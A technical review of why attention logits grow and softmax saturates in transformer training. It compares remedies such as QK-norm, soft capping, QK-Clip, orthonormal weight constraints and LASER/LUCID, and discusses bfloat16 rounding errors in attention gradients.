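Dehghani and colleagues described growing attention logits in a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the problem in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. Every model whose largest logit passed about 10,000 diverged. They predicted from the trend across model sizes that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross that value at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model diverged when they trained it. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model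 trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this happens because every logit contains the product of W_Q and W_K. A step of fixed size in W_Q changes the logits in proportion to the length of the keys, so as each matrix grows, updates to the other have a larger effect on the logits. The logits also grew when Wortsman and colleagues replaced softmax with an attention function that treats each score separately. Softmax saturation is therefore not necessary for logit growth, though it may contribute to the damage that follows.

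Saturation also begins long before 10,000. By a bound in *Learning Less Is More*, one token can have a weight of 1 − ε in a row of n tokens only if the logits span a range of at least

log((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε).

An attention weight of 0.999 among 512 tokens, the sequence length Wortsman and colleagues used, requires a logit range of only 13. A row can therefore be almost completely saturated at logits several hundred times smaller than those at which their models diverged.

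One experiment tested whether large logits are harmful in themselves by rescaling the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model to hold the largest logit near a chosen value. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000. At 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across learning rates, because the experiment set the logit size directly. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the gap between logits, since several tokens can have similarly large logits.

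Later work confirms that high learning rates produce large logits, but not that every divergence involves them. *MERIT* reports a sharp rise in the first layer's largest logit when AdamW trains GPT models with large batches, which need higher learning rates. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the training of Kimi K2, a large recent model, included a clipping method to prevent excessive attention logits.

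*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) compared divergence caused by high learning rates with divergence caused by noisy training data in models with 540 million parameters. At high learning rates, some runs diverged when the largest logit at step 1,000 exceeded 4,000. Runs that diverged because of noisy data had much smaller logits. A large logit is therefore a useful warning of divergence from a high learning rate, but runs can still diverge for other reasons without one.

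### How small gradients and loss spikes can coexist

Zhai and colleagues associate entropy collapse with large gradient norms, but a saturated softmax should produce small gradients. Both can occur in the same model because the gradient norm combines all layers and rows, and because a small gradient does not guarantee that the next step is safe.

Near a minimum with curvature λ, the gradient at a displacement x from the minimum is λx. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the size of x grows whenever ηλ exceeds 2, however small the initial gradient. At ηλ = 2.2, x changes sign and grows in size by 20 per cent at each step, becoming a million times larger in about 76 steps.

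For Adam with its usual settings, the corresponding limit on curvature is about 38/η. In the temperature experiment, curvature crossed this limit in the unstable runs but not in those that recovered. But Wortsman and colleagues explain that the limit applies to curvature after Adam's per-parameter rescaling. Zhai and colleagues measured curvature before it, so their result is suggestive but doesn't directly test whether the runs crossed the limit.

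*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports behaviour in a chemistry model that fits this account. A much lower learning rate prevented irreversible loss spikes, but it also slowed training and raised the final loss. The spikes did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers. However, a lower learning rate makes almost every kind of instability less likely, so its effect here does not show that curvature caused the spikes.

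**Near-tied rows.** Lowering the temperature also spreads the gradient less evenly across rows. If the raw logit gaps of many two-token rows are distributed smoothly around zero, cutting T tenfold makes near-ties ten times rarer but ten times as sensitive. The average sensitivity stays the same, while the average of its square grows tenfold. Most rows then pass almost no gradient, and a few pass a very large gradient.

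Rows with near-ties may be common in one batch and rare in the next, so the gradient of W_Q can jump even though most of the head is saturated. Increasing the norms of the queries and keys has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The instability after the temperature cut is consistent with this mechanism, but a few near-ties cannot be detected from entropy averaged over rows. Recording each row's logit gaps and gradients just before a spike would test the mechanism directly.

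**Adam's memory.** Adam divides each step by √v, and with the common setting β₂ = 0.999, its average v of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If the gradient is close to zero for much longer than that, v becomes tiny. When a large gradient then arrives and persists, Adam takes a first step of 3.2η, and its steps reach about 6.6η after 12 updates, compared with the normal η. With β₂ = 0.95, they never exceed 1.1η. (These figures assume that the other running average, m, uses its usual setting of 0.9.)

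*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) provides evidence for this mechanism. In a small transformer with β₂ = 0.999, v shrank by about 0.1 per cent per step before each of seven loss spikes, the rate expected when new gradients add almost nothing to it. Curvature in the direction of the gradient then crossed the stability limit. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes, including in a model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

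Small gradients can therefore create the conditions for a spike. But the averages that shrank were for the embeddings and W_V, whose gradients do not need to pass through the J of their own attention layer, so the experiment does not show that saturated attention causes such spikes. The runs of Emadi and of Wortsman and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95, so a stale average probably explains little of their instability.

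Adam's small constant ε₀ can cause a different problem by making updates too small when gradients shrink to near its value. Wortsman and colleagues found that typical gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in a model with 4.8 billion parameters they were close to the default ε₀ of 10⁻⁸. Lowering ε₀ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. They measured these gradients in feed-forward layers and traced the shrinkage to growing activations before the final normalisation, so attention saturation does not explain it.

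Some spikes begin with particular batches. Emadi's healthy models each had about nine updates with a gradient norm more than twice the recent median. All the runs saw the data in the same order, and several of these spikes, such as those at updates 1,057 to 1,059, occurred at the same point across seeds and in both designs.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, skipped the batches that set off sudden spikes and restored the earlier optimiser state, but new spikes soon followed, so the underlying weakness remained. In a matched comparison over five seeds, giving the normalisation layers learnable scales greatly reduced such spikes without changing the data.

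### When rounding errors replace the gradient

Low-precision arithmetic offers the clearest link between saturated attention and exploding gradients. The gradient at logit j is a_j(b_j − b̄), and FlashAttention computes b̄, the row's average weight gradient, as the dot product of the output gradient with the stored head output, which it has rounded to bfloat16. If the computed b̄ is too large by e, each logit's gradient changes by −e a_j, and the query's gradient changes by

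−e k̄/T, where k̄ = Σ_j a_j k_j.

Unlike the true gradient, this error does not shrink as the row saturates. It points along k̄, which nearly equals the leading key when the row is saturated.

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a well-known failure in GPT-2 training to an error of this kind. With FlashAttention in bfloat16, the loss exploded after several thousand steps. When they replayed the same batches, using standard attention only in layer 2 prevented the failure, as did computing the head output in 32-bit precision for six of that layer's twelve heads.

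The error arose in rows where several tokens tied for the highest score, which gave each of them a weight of exactly 1 before normalisation. In the affected components, most values were negative and their sums tended to round in the same direction, so the errors in b̄ had a consistent sign. Because k̄ was similar for many tokens, these errors accumulated in W_Q instead of cancelling.

Qiu and Yao then changed the number that the program subtracts from tied scores before taking exponentials. This change affects only the rounding, because the attention weights would stay the same in exact arithmetic. The modified model trained stably for 600,000 steps. This result is much more specific evidence than changing the learning rate or weight norms would provide, although it covers only one type of failure in one family of models.

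Chen, Dong and colleagues found a related failure that took far longer to appear. Their run with FlashAttention-3 looked normal for 25 billion tokens, then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. They froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed only the backward pass of attention in layers 5 and 11 in 32-bit precision. This left the outputs and the loss unchanged but reduced the gradient norm of the whole model by more than a factor of 100, which means almost all of the apparent gradient was rounding error.

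Correcting b̄ removed most of this error but left a second source. The exact logit gradients of a row sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every key has no effect on the query's gradient. Rounding the logit gradients to bfloat16 leaves a small nonzero sum ρ, which adds an error of ρk̄/T to the query's gradient. With two keys, this error can be as large as the true gradient if k̄ is 128 times as long as the difference between the keys.

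The effect can occur without a sharp row. Chen, Dong and colleagues construct an example with four equally weighted keys that all have 65,536 as their first component. The exact gradient in that component is zero, but rounding one logit gradient from 1.003 to 1 makes the computed value −24.

They trained the same model with several corrections. The first two result columns show layer 11 after 33.6 billion tokens, and the last covers the run to 50 billion.

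| Attention calculation | Logit scale | Rows with a weight above 0.999 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 51,057 | 99.4% | Gradient explosion, loss 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention |
| Average key subtracted | 17,272 | 74% | Gradient explosion about 3 billion tokens later |
| More accurate head output | 49,158 | 99.6% | Stable, loss 0.01–0.02 higher |
| More accurate head output and zero sum restored | 7 | 0% | Stable, same loss as with 32-bit attention |
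| 32-bit attention | 7 | 0% | Stable |

Saturation can occur without instability. In the run where the only change was a more accurate head output, almost every row in layer 11 was saturated, yet training stayed stable and lost little accuracy. The logit scale was also far above 10,000, the level at which the models of Wortsman and colleagues diverged, so that threshold is not universal. However, their threshold was based on the largest logit in the first layer early in training, whereas the logits in this run grew in a few middle layers much later.

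Restoring the zero sum changed only the backward pass, and it kept the logits small throughout training. Rounding errors therefore helped cause the saturation in these runs, and they also produced the false gradients that followed. Larger keys increase the error, which makes queries and keys grow further. The experiment used one model size and one type of graphics processor, so it does not show how much of the logit growth in other runs comes from rounding errors.

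Rounding may also have contributed to the earlier divergences at high learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues trained in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 64 near 10,000. If their program stored the attention logits in that format, rounding would have erased most differences that matter to the softmax.

Low numerical precision can also destabilise training, even when attention logits stay bounded. All the models trained by Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues used QK-norm, but some still diverged late in training because Adam made the average output score drift away from zero. Output scores are converted into next-token probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, so the drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But bfloat16 rounds large scores so coarsely that small differences can change or disappear. For example, 760, 752 and 750 become 760, 752 and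 752.

They tested this by changing only the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. Runs that stored the layer's weights in bfloat16 failed first, and runs that used bfloat16 only for the layer's calculation failed later. With 32-bit precision, all five runs stayed stable for 16 billion tokens, even though their output scores also kept growing. The learning rate of 0.1 was deliberately high, so failures at ordinary learning rates may take longer to appear or have other causes.

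## Which methods keep the gap bounded, and at what cost?

A limit on the logits can stop them from growing into the thousands and still leave attention saturated. In a row of 1,024 tokens, the exponential bound on the softmax Jacobian J begins to constrain it at a logit gap of about 8. The usual settings of the methods below allow gaps from 16 to 200 or more, so they mainly prevent runaway logits rather than small gradients.

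### QK-norm

QK-norm fixes the length of every query and key. With unit-length vectors q̂ and k̂_j and a multiplier c, the logits are

z_j = c (q̂ · k̂_j).

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Every logit therefore lies between −c and c, and no gap exceeds 2c, however large W_Q and W_K become.

Many models use RMSNorm for this step. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its components, so the vector has length √d. With T = √d, this is equivalent to setting c = √d, so the gap can reach 16 for d = 64 and 22.6 for d = 128. In a row of 1,024 tokens, if one token's logit is 16 above all the others, the other 1,023 tokens share about 0.01 per cent of the weight.

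*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports that models with about 8 billion parameters diverged within a few thousand training steps. Their attention logits had become extremely large and their attention weights almost one-hot. With normalised queries and keys (QK-norm), an 8-billion-parameter model trained without diverging. Dehghani et al. then used QK-norm to train the 22-billion-parameter model for 177,000 steps.

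That model has 48 heads of dimension 128 and attends over 256 image patches. At the initial values of the learned gains in its normalisation layers, the logit gap can reach 22.6, which would leave less than a ten-millionth of the attention weight outside the leading patch. The normalisation therefore still allowed nearly one-hot attention, but it prevented logits in the thousands, which may be what mattered for stability.

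If c is learned, the limit on the logits can change during training. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) uses unit-length queries and keys with one learned number per head. RMSNorm usually learns a gain for each component, which makes the limit on a logit √d times the largest product of a query gain and the matching key gain.

If a row has two tokens and the correct token's cosine is higher by Δ, the gap is cΔ. Raising c always lowers the loss, so c keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time, like the gap in the earlier two-token model. QK-norm with a learned c therefore moves the unbounded scale from the query and key matrices to a few numbers, which are easy to clamp during training.

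The starting value of c matters too. *IMU-1* (2026) gives a formula with RMSNorm and a learned gain that starts at 1, but without the division by √d. For d = 64, c therefore starts at 64, which allows a gap of 128. Random queries and keys would then produce logits with a standard deviation of 8, as in the case without division by √d, where about two keys receive most of the attention weight in a row.

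QK-norm is now common in open language models. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports applying RMSNorm directly to the queries and to the shared entries that serve as keys and values. Its developers found that this prevents exploding logits, so they did not use QK-Clip, the weight-clipping method described below.

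### What QK-norm costs

The two normalisations in each attention block add computation, which slows training. Anson and Aitchison (2025) found in *Controlling changes to attention logits* that removing them made training about 10 per cent faster for models with about 1 billion parameters.

A second cost concerned multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design that saves memory during text generation. Instead of storing every past key, MLA stores a short vector u_t for each token t and computes the score from it directly:

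q · (u_t W) = (q Wᵀ) · u_t.

Here W is the matrix that would expand u_t into a full key. Normalising the key seems to require the full key, which the design avoids recomputing. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a 1.04-trillion-parameter model, gives this as the reason for rejecting QK-norm.

*QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obstacle is avoidable. The normalisation divides the whole key by a single number, its root mean square. A program can compute and store this number once, when the token arrives, and later multiply the score by its inverse. The learned gains are the same for every token, so the program can merge them into the query. In a benchmark with contexts from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, the stored numbers enlarged the cache by 2.8 per cent and slowed generation by 1 to 2 per cent.

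QK-norm also discards the lengths of the queries and keys, which in ordinary attention give each token its own query scale and key scale. Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models use key lengths by swapping them between texts while keeping each key's direction. The swap raised the loss by 0.188 in a 190-million-parameter model with standard attention, and by 0.00012 with QK-norm.

The first result shows that the standard model learned to rely on key lengths, but it doesn't show that a model needs them. Tao and colleagues also trained both designs at five sizes, using the same data and random seeds for both at each size. They measured accuracy as the average over eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

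| Parameters | Validation loss, standard | Validation loss, QK-norm | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, QK-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 4.19 | 4.10 | 37.8% | 39.9% |
| 370M | 3.54 | 3.52 | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| 760M | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| 1B | 3.09 | 3.09 | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| 7B | 2.89 | 2.90 | 55.9% | 55.5% |

QK-norm helped the smallest model and made almost no difference in models with 760 million parameters or more. Any harm from discarding the query and key lengths is barely visible in these averages.

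### Soft capping

Soft capping leaves the queries and keys alone and squeezes each logit instead:

z′ = c tanh(z/c).

For small z, the tanh changes almost nothing. For large z, it levels off, so every capped logit lies between −c and c and no gap reaches 2c. The derivative of z′ with respect to z is

1 − tanh²(z/c),

and the gradient at the original logit contains this factor as well as J. The next table uses c = 50.

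| Logit before the cap | Logit after the cap | Derivative of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 49.97 | 0.0013 |
| 500 | 50.00 | 0.000000008 |

Far above the cap, the cap's derivative is about 4e^(−2z/c), so it vanishes exponentially, as J does. The cap partly offsets this by narrowing the gap, which keeps J larger. Suppose the top two logits of a row are 200 and 150. Without a cap, the gap is 50 and the factor a(1 − a) is about 2 × 10⁻²². With the cap, the logits become 49.97 and 49.75, and a(1 − a) is 0.247. Multiplying by the cap's derivative gives 0.0003 for the leader and 0.002 for the runner-up. Both are small, but far larger than the factor without the cap.

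The drawback is that the head can no longer separate the two tokens. The cap also does almost nothing for ordinary saturation, since logits of 10 and 0 become 9.9 and 0 and the softmax stays almost as sharp.

Anson and Aitchison list soft capping, which Gemma 2 used, among the standard remedies for large logits. *Kimi K2* notes, however, that the cap does not stop the query-key products themselves from growing. The softmax receives only the capped values, but low-precision arithmetic still has to represent the uncapped ones. Soft capping also needs a tanh for every query-key pair, while QK-norm needs only one normalisation per vector.

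*Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) combines QK-norm with a logit cap, on the hypothesis that they complement each other. With d = 128 and gains of 1, QK-norm keeps logits within 11.3, and a cap at 50 would change them by less than 2 per cent. The cap would matter only if the learned gains grew several-fold.

### QK-Clip

QK-Clip acts on the weights, and only when a logit gets too large. During each training step, the program records S, the largest logit that a head produced on the current batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the program shrinks the head's query and key matrices after the optimiser's update:

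W_Q ← √γ W_Q and W_K ← √γ W_K, with γ = min(1, τ/S).

Each logit includes the product of both matrices, so it is multiplied by γ. For example, if S is 400 and τ is 100, each matrix is halved and every logit of the head falls to a quarter of its previous value.

*Kimi K2* introduced the method for training with Muon. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token, the largest logit quickly passed 1,000 under plain Muon. The report's hypothesis is that Muon updates, which have many strong directions, are more likely than Adam updates to line up with the strong directions already in W_Q and W_K. Because each logit multiplies the two matrices together, their growth would compound.

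The developers trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a threshold of τ = 100 and saw no loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 per cent of the heads passed the threshold at least once. After that, the largest logit of every head fell below 100 and the clipping stopped. In a model with 3 billion parameters, lowering the threshold to 30 had a negligible effect on the loss. QK-Clip is therefore compatible with stable training at a very large scale. The developers did not train the full model without it, so it is unclear how unstable that model would have been.

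**What QK-Clip does not bound.** The threshold applies to logits from a batch that the model has already processed, so the next batch can exceed it. S is also the largest logit, not the largest absolute value. A row with logits of 50 and −500 has a gap of 550 and would not trigger the clipping. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes a stricter version, which clips when

max‖q‖ · max‖k‖ / √d

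exceeds the threshold. No logit, positive or negative, can exceed this product on the tokens it covers, so their gaps stay within 2τ. But long vectors can trigger this version even if they never point the same way.

QK-Clip needs little extra computation because the fast attention algorithm already tracks the largest logit of each row. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with Muon and QK-Clip, found that combining these maxima into one number per head adds negligible work.

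A greater drawback of QK-Clip is that it performs worse than QK-norm at high learning rates. Anson and Aitchison compared QK-norm with QK-Clip at thresholds of 30 and 100, training each model for 5,000 steps with Muon. At a learning rate of 0.003, QK-Clip gave a higher loss, especially with MLA, and at 0.03 it was unstable. Han and colleagues also got better results with QK-norm in 400-million-parameter MLA models trained on 100 billion tokens. QK-norm averaged 46.33 per cent accuracy on eight tasks, against 44.75 for QK-Clip. At a learning rate of 0.02, the QK-Clip run failed after 884 steps, while the QK-norm run stayed stable. A likely reason is that QK-Clip corrects the weights only after an update, and at a high learning rate a single update can do a lot of damage.

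*DriveZero* (2026) compared QK-Clip, at a threshold of 1,000, with QK-norm and with using neither in the vision model of a self-driving system. When the trained model ran in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, its outputs changed least with QK-Clip, by an average of 0.004.

No single clipping threshold suits every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the largest logit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, is about 4,800, and that between 26 and 28 of its heads have logits above 100. These heads are attention sinks, whose large logits come from constant bias vectors added to the queries and keys. Clipping the most extreme head to 100 would divide all its logits by 48 and could change what it does. During fine-tuning, the largest logit stayed within 1 per cent of its original value, so there was no growth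 to prevent.

### Weight decay and smaller steps

Weight decay limits the weight norms but only loosely limits the gap. Suppose each update subtracts η(U + λW) from a matrix W, where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and the largest singular value of U is at most 1, as under an idealised Muon. The largest singular value of W then cannot settle above 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, that limit is 10 for both W_Q and W_K. For token vectors of length √768, the normalised length in GPT-2 Small, and d = 64, a logit could reach

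768 × 10 × 10 / 8 = 9,600.

The norms come close to this limit only if successive updates keep pointing in the same direction, so typical logits are much smaller. But Kimi K2's developers used weight decay throughout, and an eighth of the heads still exceeded 100 and triggered the clipping. Weight decay adds almost no computation, but decay strong enough to limit the gap would also shrink useful weights.

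Anson and Aitchison limit how fast the logits change instead of how large they are. A step in W_Q or W_K changes the logits in proportion to the norm of the other matrix, so they make each matrix's learning rate inversely proportional to the other's norm. For input vectors of fixed length, one step can then change a logit by at most a constant, but these changes can add up over many steps, so the gap has no fixed limit.

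In their comparison, this method was stable at a learning rate of 0.03, where QK-Clip was not. With standard attention it did slightly worse than QK-norm, and with MLA it had the lowest loss of the practical methods. Each run covered only about a billion tokens, too few to show whether logits would slowly rise later. Using a lower, fixed learning rate for W_Q and W_K also prevented instability but gave a higher loss.

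### Orthonormal weights

A stricter approach fixes the singular values of the weight matrices. σReparam fixes the largest one but multiplies the matrix by a learned number, so the largest singular value can still change during training. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) compares two constraints without such a multiplier.

The Stiefel constraint requires WᵀW = I. The columns of W then have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so every singular value is 1. If no token vector is longer than R, multiplying by W_Q or W_K cannot make it longer, and each logit has a size of at most R²/√d. The gap therefore satisfies

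g ≤ 2R²/√d.

The DGram constraint keeps the columns perpendicular but leaves their lengths free. Yoshihara shows with an example that the gap can therefore be arbitrarily large. Let W_Q and W_K both be κ times the identity matrix, padded with rows of zeros. Let the first token have a 1 in its first component and zeros elsewhere, and let all the other tokens be zero. The first token's logit for itself is κ²/√d, and its logits for the others are zero. No token is longer than 1, but as κ grows, the gap grows without limit and J goes to zero.

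Yoshihara also proves that J cannot vanish under the Stiefel constraint. If every logit lies between −M and M, each of the n weights in a row is at least

ε = e^(−2M)/n.

In a row of two or more tokens, each weight is also at most 1 − ε, so each diagonal entry of J is at least ε(1 − ε). With M = R²/√d, the size of J therefore has a positive lower bound that does not depend on the weights.

The limit is positive but can be far too small to matter. For normalised token vectors in GPT-2 Small, R² is 768 and M is 96, so the gap can reach 192. For 1,024 tokens, the guaranteed minimum size of J is then about 10⁻⁸⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The constraint stops the weights from enlarging the logits, but as Yoshihara notes, the token vectors can still cause saturation.

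The experiments trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Muon on 3.3 billion tokens, with different constraints on the attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Attention matrices | Feed-forward matrices | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Unconstrained | 3.3855 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.3679 |
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.3544 |
| DGram | DGram | Unstable |
| DGram | Stiefel | Unstable |

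Both runs with DGram attention failed, and the largest singular value of their attention matrices exploded beforehand. This fits the theory, but the cause is uncertain for three reasons. Only the unconstrained run used weight decay on these matrices, so weight decay might have stabilised DGram attention. The plotted singular value is the largest across all attention matrices, including the value and output matrices, which do not affect the gap. Yoshihara also did not record logits, entropy or gradients.

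The step that restores the DGram constraint after each update may also have contributed. As the paper defines it, with singular values in the usual descending order, this step turns diag(1, 2) into diag(2, 1), even though diag(1, 2) already satisfies the constraint. It can therefore swap the scales of two columns when no correction is needed. The step caused no instability in the feed-forward layers, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

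The differences between the stable runs are 0.03 or less and were measured with only one random seed. The Stiefel constraint also adds computation, because each update needs 20 inner iterations to find a permitted direction and another step to make the matrix satisfy the constraint again.

### Can a bounded head stay sharp over a long context?

The methods differ in what they limit and in how large a gap they allow. The figures for weight decay and the Stiefel constraint assume token vectors of length √768 and d = 64.

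| Method | What it limits | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| QK-norm, c fixed at √128 | Logits | 22.6 |
| QK-norm, c learned | Logits, but the limit can rise | 2c |
| Soft cap at 50 | Logits, but not the products before the cap | 100 |
| QK-Clip at 100 | Weights, when a logit is too large | No strict limit |
| Adjusted learning rates | Change in the weights at each step | No limit |
| Muon with weight decay of 0.1 | Weights | 19,200 |
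| Stiefel | Weights | 192 |
| DGram | Angles between columns, but not their lengths | No limit |

A token needs a lead of about 11.8 over equal rivals to get half the weight among 128,000 tokens. Every limit in the table is above that, but QK-norm reaches its maximum gap only if all the rivals point in the opposite direction to the query. Unrelated keys are nearly perpendicular to it. With c = √d, their logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so n of them add about n√e to the softmax sum. A key that matches the query perfectly adds e^c. Its weight is then:

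| Number of tokens | c = 8 (d = 64) | c = 11.3 (d = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 128,000 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

With a fixed c, even a perfect match gets little weight in a very long text. Yet the same c can saturate a short row. With only two visible tokens and c = 8, the weaker one can get less than a millionth of the weight, so no fixed value suits both the start and the end of a long text. Learning c largely solves the problem at the end, since doubling it to 22.6 for d = 128 raises a perfect match's weight at 128,000 tokens above 0.999. But all the queries of a head share c, so raising it also sharpens the queries that should attend broadly.

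Tao and colleagues found some evidence that QK-norm weakens attention to relevant text. They hid one or more relevant sentences ("needles") among distracting ones and measured how strongly attention from the end of the question favoured the relevant text, averaged over all layers of their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Standard | QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| One needle | 0.272 | 0.238 |
| Two needles | 0.352 | 0.318 |
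| Three needles | 0.418 | 0.415 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.342 | 0.290 |

The contrast was lower with QK-norm in all four tests, though only slightly with three needles. Tao and colleagues measured attention, not answer accuracy, and their length comparison stopped at 600 tokens. At that length, a perfect match could still get 99 per cent of the weight with d = 128 and c = 11.3, so the limit on the logits is unlikely to explain the difference. The loss of separate query and key lengths is a more plausible cause.

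Weaker contrast could matter more in longer texts. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) found that retrieval errors became more common in LLaMA-2 models as attention entropy rose with text length. This is a correlation, and both errors and entropy could have risen because the texts were longer than those in training.

*QUEST* (2026) is designed to keep information that QK-norm removes. It normalises the keys but not the queries, so each query's length can set how sharp its attention is. The logit gap is limited only by that length, which can still grow. In Tao and colleagues' comparison of 190-million-parameter models, QUEST had a perplexity of 116.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 111.8 for QK-norm and 122.8 for standard attention.

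Tao and colleagues' method, QK-MAP, passes each token vector through sines and cosines before computing queries and keys. These features always have the same length, but their pattern changes with the length of the original vector. QK-MAP had the lowest perplexity in that comparison, 95.6, and in the 7-billion-parameter models it raised the one-needle contrast to 0.338. It does not bound the gap, because W_Q and W_K act after the sines and cosines and can still grow.

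## Can attention be sharp and still pass a gradient?

To retrieve the value of a single token, a head needs an attention weight close to 1 on that token, but the softmax Jacobian J for that attention row is then close to zero. *LUCID* (Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma, because a temperature low enough for precise retrieval leaves almost no gradient, and raising it to restore the gradient blurs the retrieval.

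Two tokens with one-component values v₁ and v₂ show the conflict. If token 1 has weight a, the head output is o = av₁ + (1 − a)v₂, and its derivative with respect to token 1's logit is

∂o/∂z₁ = a(1 − a)(v₁ − v₂).

At a = 0.999 or a = 0.001, only a thousandth of the difference between the values reaches the gradient. Several designs try to avoid this by changing how the head combines values, what the values contain, or the softmax itself.

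### LASER: attention over exponentiated values

Duvvuri and Dhillon (2025), in *LASER*, apply attention to the exponentials of the values and then take a logarithm, separately for each component:

o = log(Σ_j a_j exp(v_j)).

With two tokens, the derivative becomes

∂o/∂z₁ = a(1 − a)(e^(v₁) − e^(v₂)) / (ae^(v₁) + (1 − a)e^(v₂)).

When e^(v₁) is much larger than e^(v₂), this is approximately 1 − a. This no longer contains the factor a, so token 1 can receive a large gradient even when its weight is small. The approximation fails if a is so small that the second term of the denominator dominates. The gradient is still small when a is close to 1, because 1 − a is then close to zero.

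An equivalent form shows when the derivative stays large. Let h be token 1's logit minus token 2's, Δ = v₁ − v₂, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Then

∂o/∂z₁ = σ(h + Δ) − σ(h).

The value difference therefore acts like an addition to the logit difference. In the next table, v₂ = 0 and h = −10, so token 2 has 99.995 per cent of the weight.

| Δ | Derivative, standard attention | Derivative, LASER | Output, LASER |
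|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.0002 | −0.00005 | −0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.0007 | 0.99 | 5.0 |

LASER restores the gradient only when the trailing token's value exceeds the leading token's by about as much as its logit falls below the leading token's. If the trailing token has the lower value, its gradient can be smaller than in standard attention. A head's value vectors have many components, so the right token will often have a higher value in some of them.

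The last column shows that at Δ = 15, the output is 5.0 even though a token with value 0 holds almost all the weight. The gradient is large because the trailing token strongly influences the output, but this influence also prevents sharp retrieval, despite the sharp attention weights.

Exponentials of large values can overflow, so Duvvuri and Dhillon subtract the largest value in each component before exponentiating and add it back after the logarithm. Without this step, training a model with 2.2 billion parameters failed. The rest of the calculation can use existing attention code.

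LASER lowered the test loss of a language model with 301 million parameters from 2.641 to 2.595. It raised average accuracy on downstream tests from 62.3 to 63.4 per cent in a model with 2.2 billion parameters, and from 52.5 to 54.0 per cent in one with 7.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens. Of the 11 tests in that last comparison, BoolQ and RTE, which both have two answer choices, accounted for 60 per cent of the gain.

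### LUCID: removing the overlap between keys

A query that matches one key also gives high scores to similar keys. LUCID leaves the softmax temperature alone and corrects the values for this overlap. It first rescales all keys to length √d, then measures the overlap between token i and each earlier token j by

P_ij = exp(√d (cos_ij − 1)),

where cos_ij is the cosine between their keys. The overlap is 1 for identical directions. For d = 64, it is 0.5 at a cosine of 0.91 and 0.0003 for perpendicular keys. Each token then gets a corrected value

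y_i = v_i − Σ_(j<i) P_ij y_j,

and the head applies ordinary attention to these corrected values. In matrix form, with ones on the diagonal of P, the output is AP⁻¹V. The matrix P⁻¹ is called a preconditioner.

Suppose that two keys have an overlap of 0.5, so y₁ = v₁ and y₂ = v₂ − 0.5v₁. If the query equals key 2 and all these vectors have length √d, the attention weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The output is

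(1/3)v₁ + (2/3)(v₂ − 0.5v₁) = (2/3)v₂.

Token 1's value has cancelled completely, while the norm of J is 0.44, close to its maximum of 0.5. So retrieval can be precise without a sharp attention row.

The cancellation works less well for older tokens. If the query equals key 1 instead, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the output is (1/2)v₁ + (1/3)v₂. The coefficient of the wanted value, v₁, is only 1.5 times that of v₂, compared with twice in ordinary attention. Each value is corrected for overlap only with earlier tokens, so exact retrieval is guaranteed only for the newest of several similar keys.

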